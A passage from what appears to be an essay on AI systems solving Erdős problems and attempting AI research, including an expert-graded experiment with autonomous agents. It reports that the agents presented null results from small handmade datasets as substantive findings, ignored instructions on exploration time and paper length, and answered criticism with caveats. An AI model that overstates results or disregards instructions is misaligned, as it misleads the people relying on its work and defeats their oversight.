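Solving it took more than looking up an answer, because none existed. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to recognise a significant new idea. Cirstea could count such a solution as a recombination that was still worth finding, while dxu could count it as an insight that required a better model.

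A model may also find a good argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model's 18-page proof of another result on an Erdős problem. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. The low scores may therefore understate the models' mathematical ability.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large release by OpenAI that month. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that an internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified at release. So the 3% success rate in August was not a lasting limit on AI systems. But we can't tell from these solutions how much the scaffold contributed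 without a run of the same model in a simpler scaffold.

### Research that no program can check

A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, but no program can reliably judge whether an experiment in AI research was worth doing. Kirgis and colleagues therefore had experts grade the work. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results.

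Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, \$3,000 of model credits, further credits for experiments and full web access. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

According to dxu, the agents could think of plausible hypotheses but failed at designing a sound experiment and interpreting the results. They proposed approaches that closely resembled those of the original authors, but tested them on small datasets that they had put together by hand or generated artificially. When these tests showed no effect, the agents presented that as a substantive finding.

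Feedback didn't solve this. The agents had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms matched those the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the research. In *RefineBench*, models could usually fix faults once someone pointed them out, but acting on the criticism here would have meant redoing much of the work.

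A better scaffold might have prevented some of the other failures. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. A program could enforce a page limit or keep an agent from stopping early. It could also force the agent to start again after a bad review, but the agent would still have to come up with a better study.

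To check whether the scaffold had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for that model. Nearly all the same failures occurred, which makes it less likely that the first scaffold alone caused them. But because they changed both the model and the scaffold, the test doesn't show how much a better scaffold could have helped Opus 4.8. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

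The results fit a possibility that one participant in the LessWrong thread had raised, that systems might often complete a well-defined task for someone who understands their limits but be unable to direct research. People who can direct research would then be the bottleneck, and the speed-up would be moderate.

None of these tests measured the ability to choose a research question. Bloom picked the conjectures, Lackenby picked his problem, and Kirgis and colleagues took theirs from existing papers. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. To test whether a scaffold helps a model find the right question, researchers could have one model propose and carry out projects in a simple scaffold and an elaborate one, with the same budget, and have experts judge the results without knowing which scaffold was used. They would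 also need to let the model make many attempts in the simple scaffold and submit its best project, because otherwise the elaborate scaffold could win just by producing more projects to choose from.
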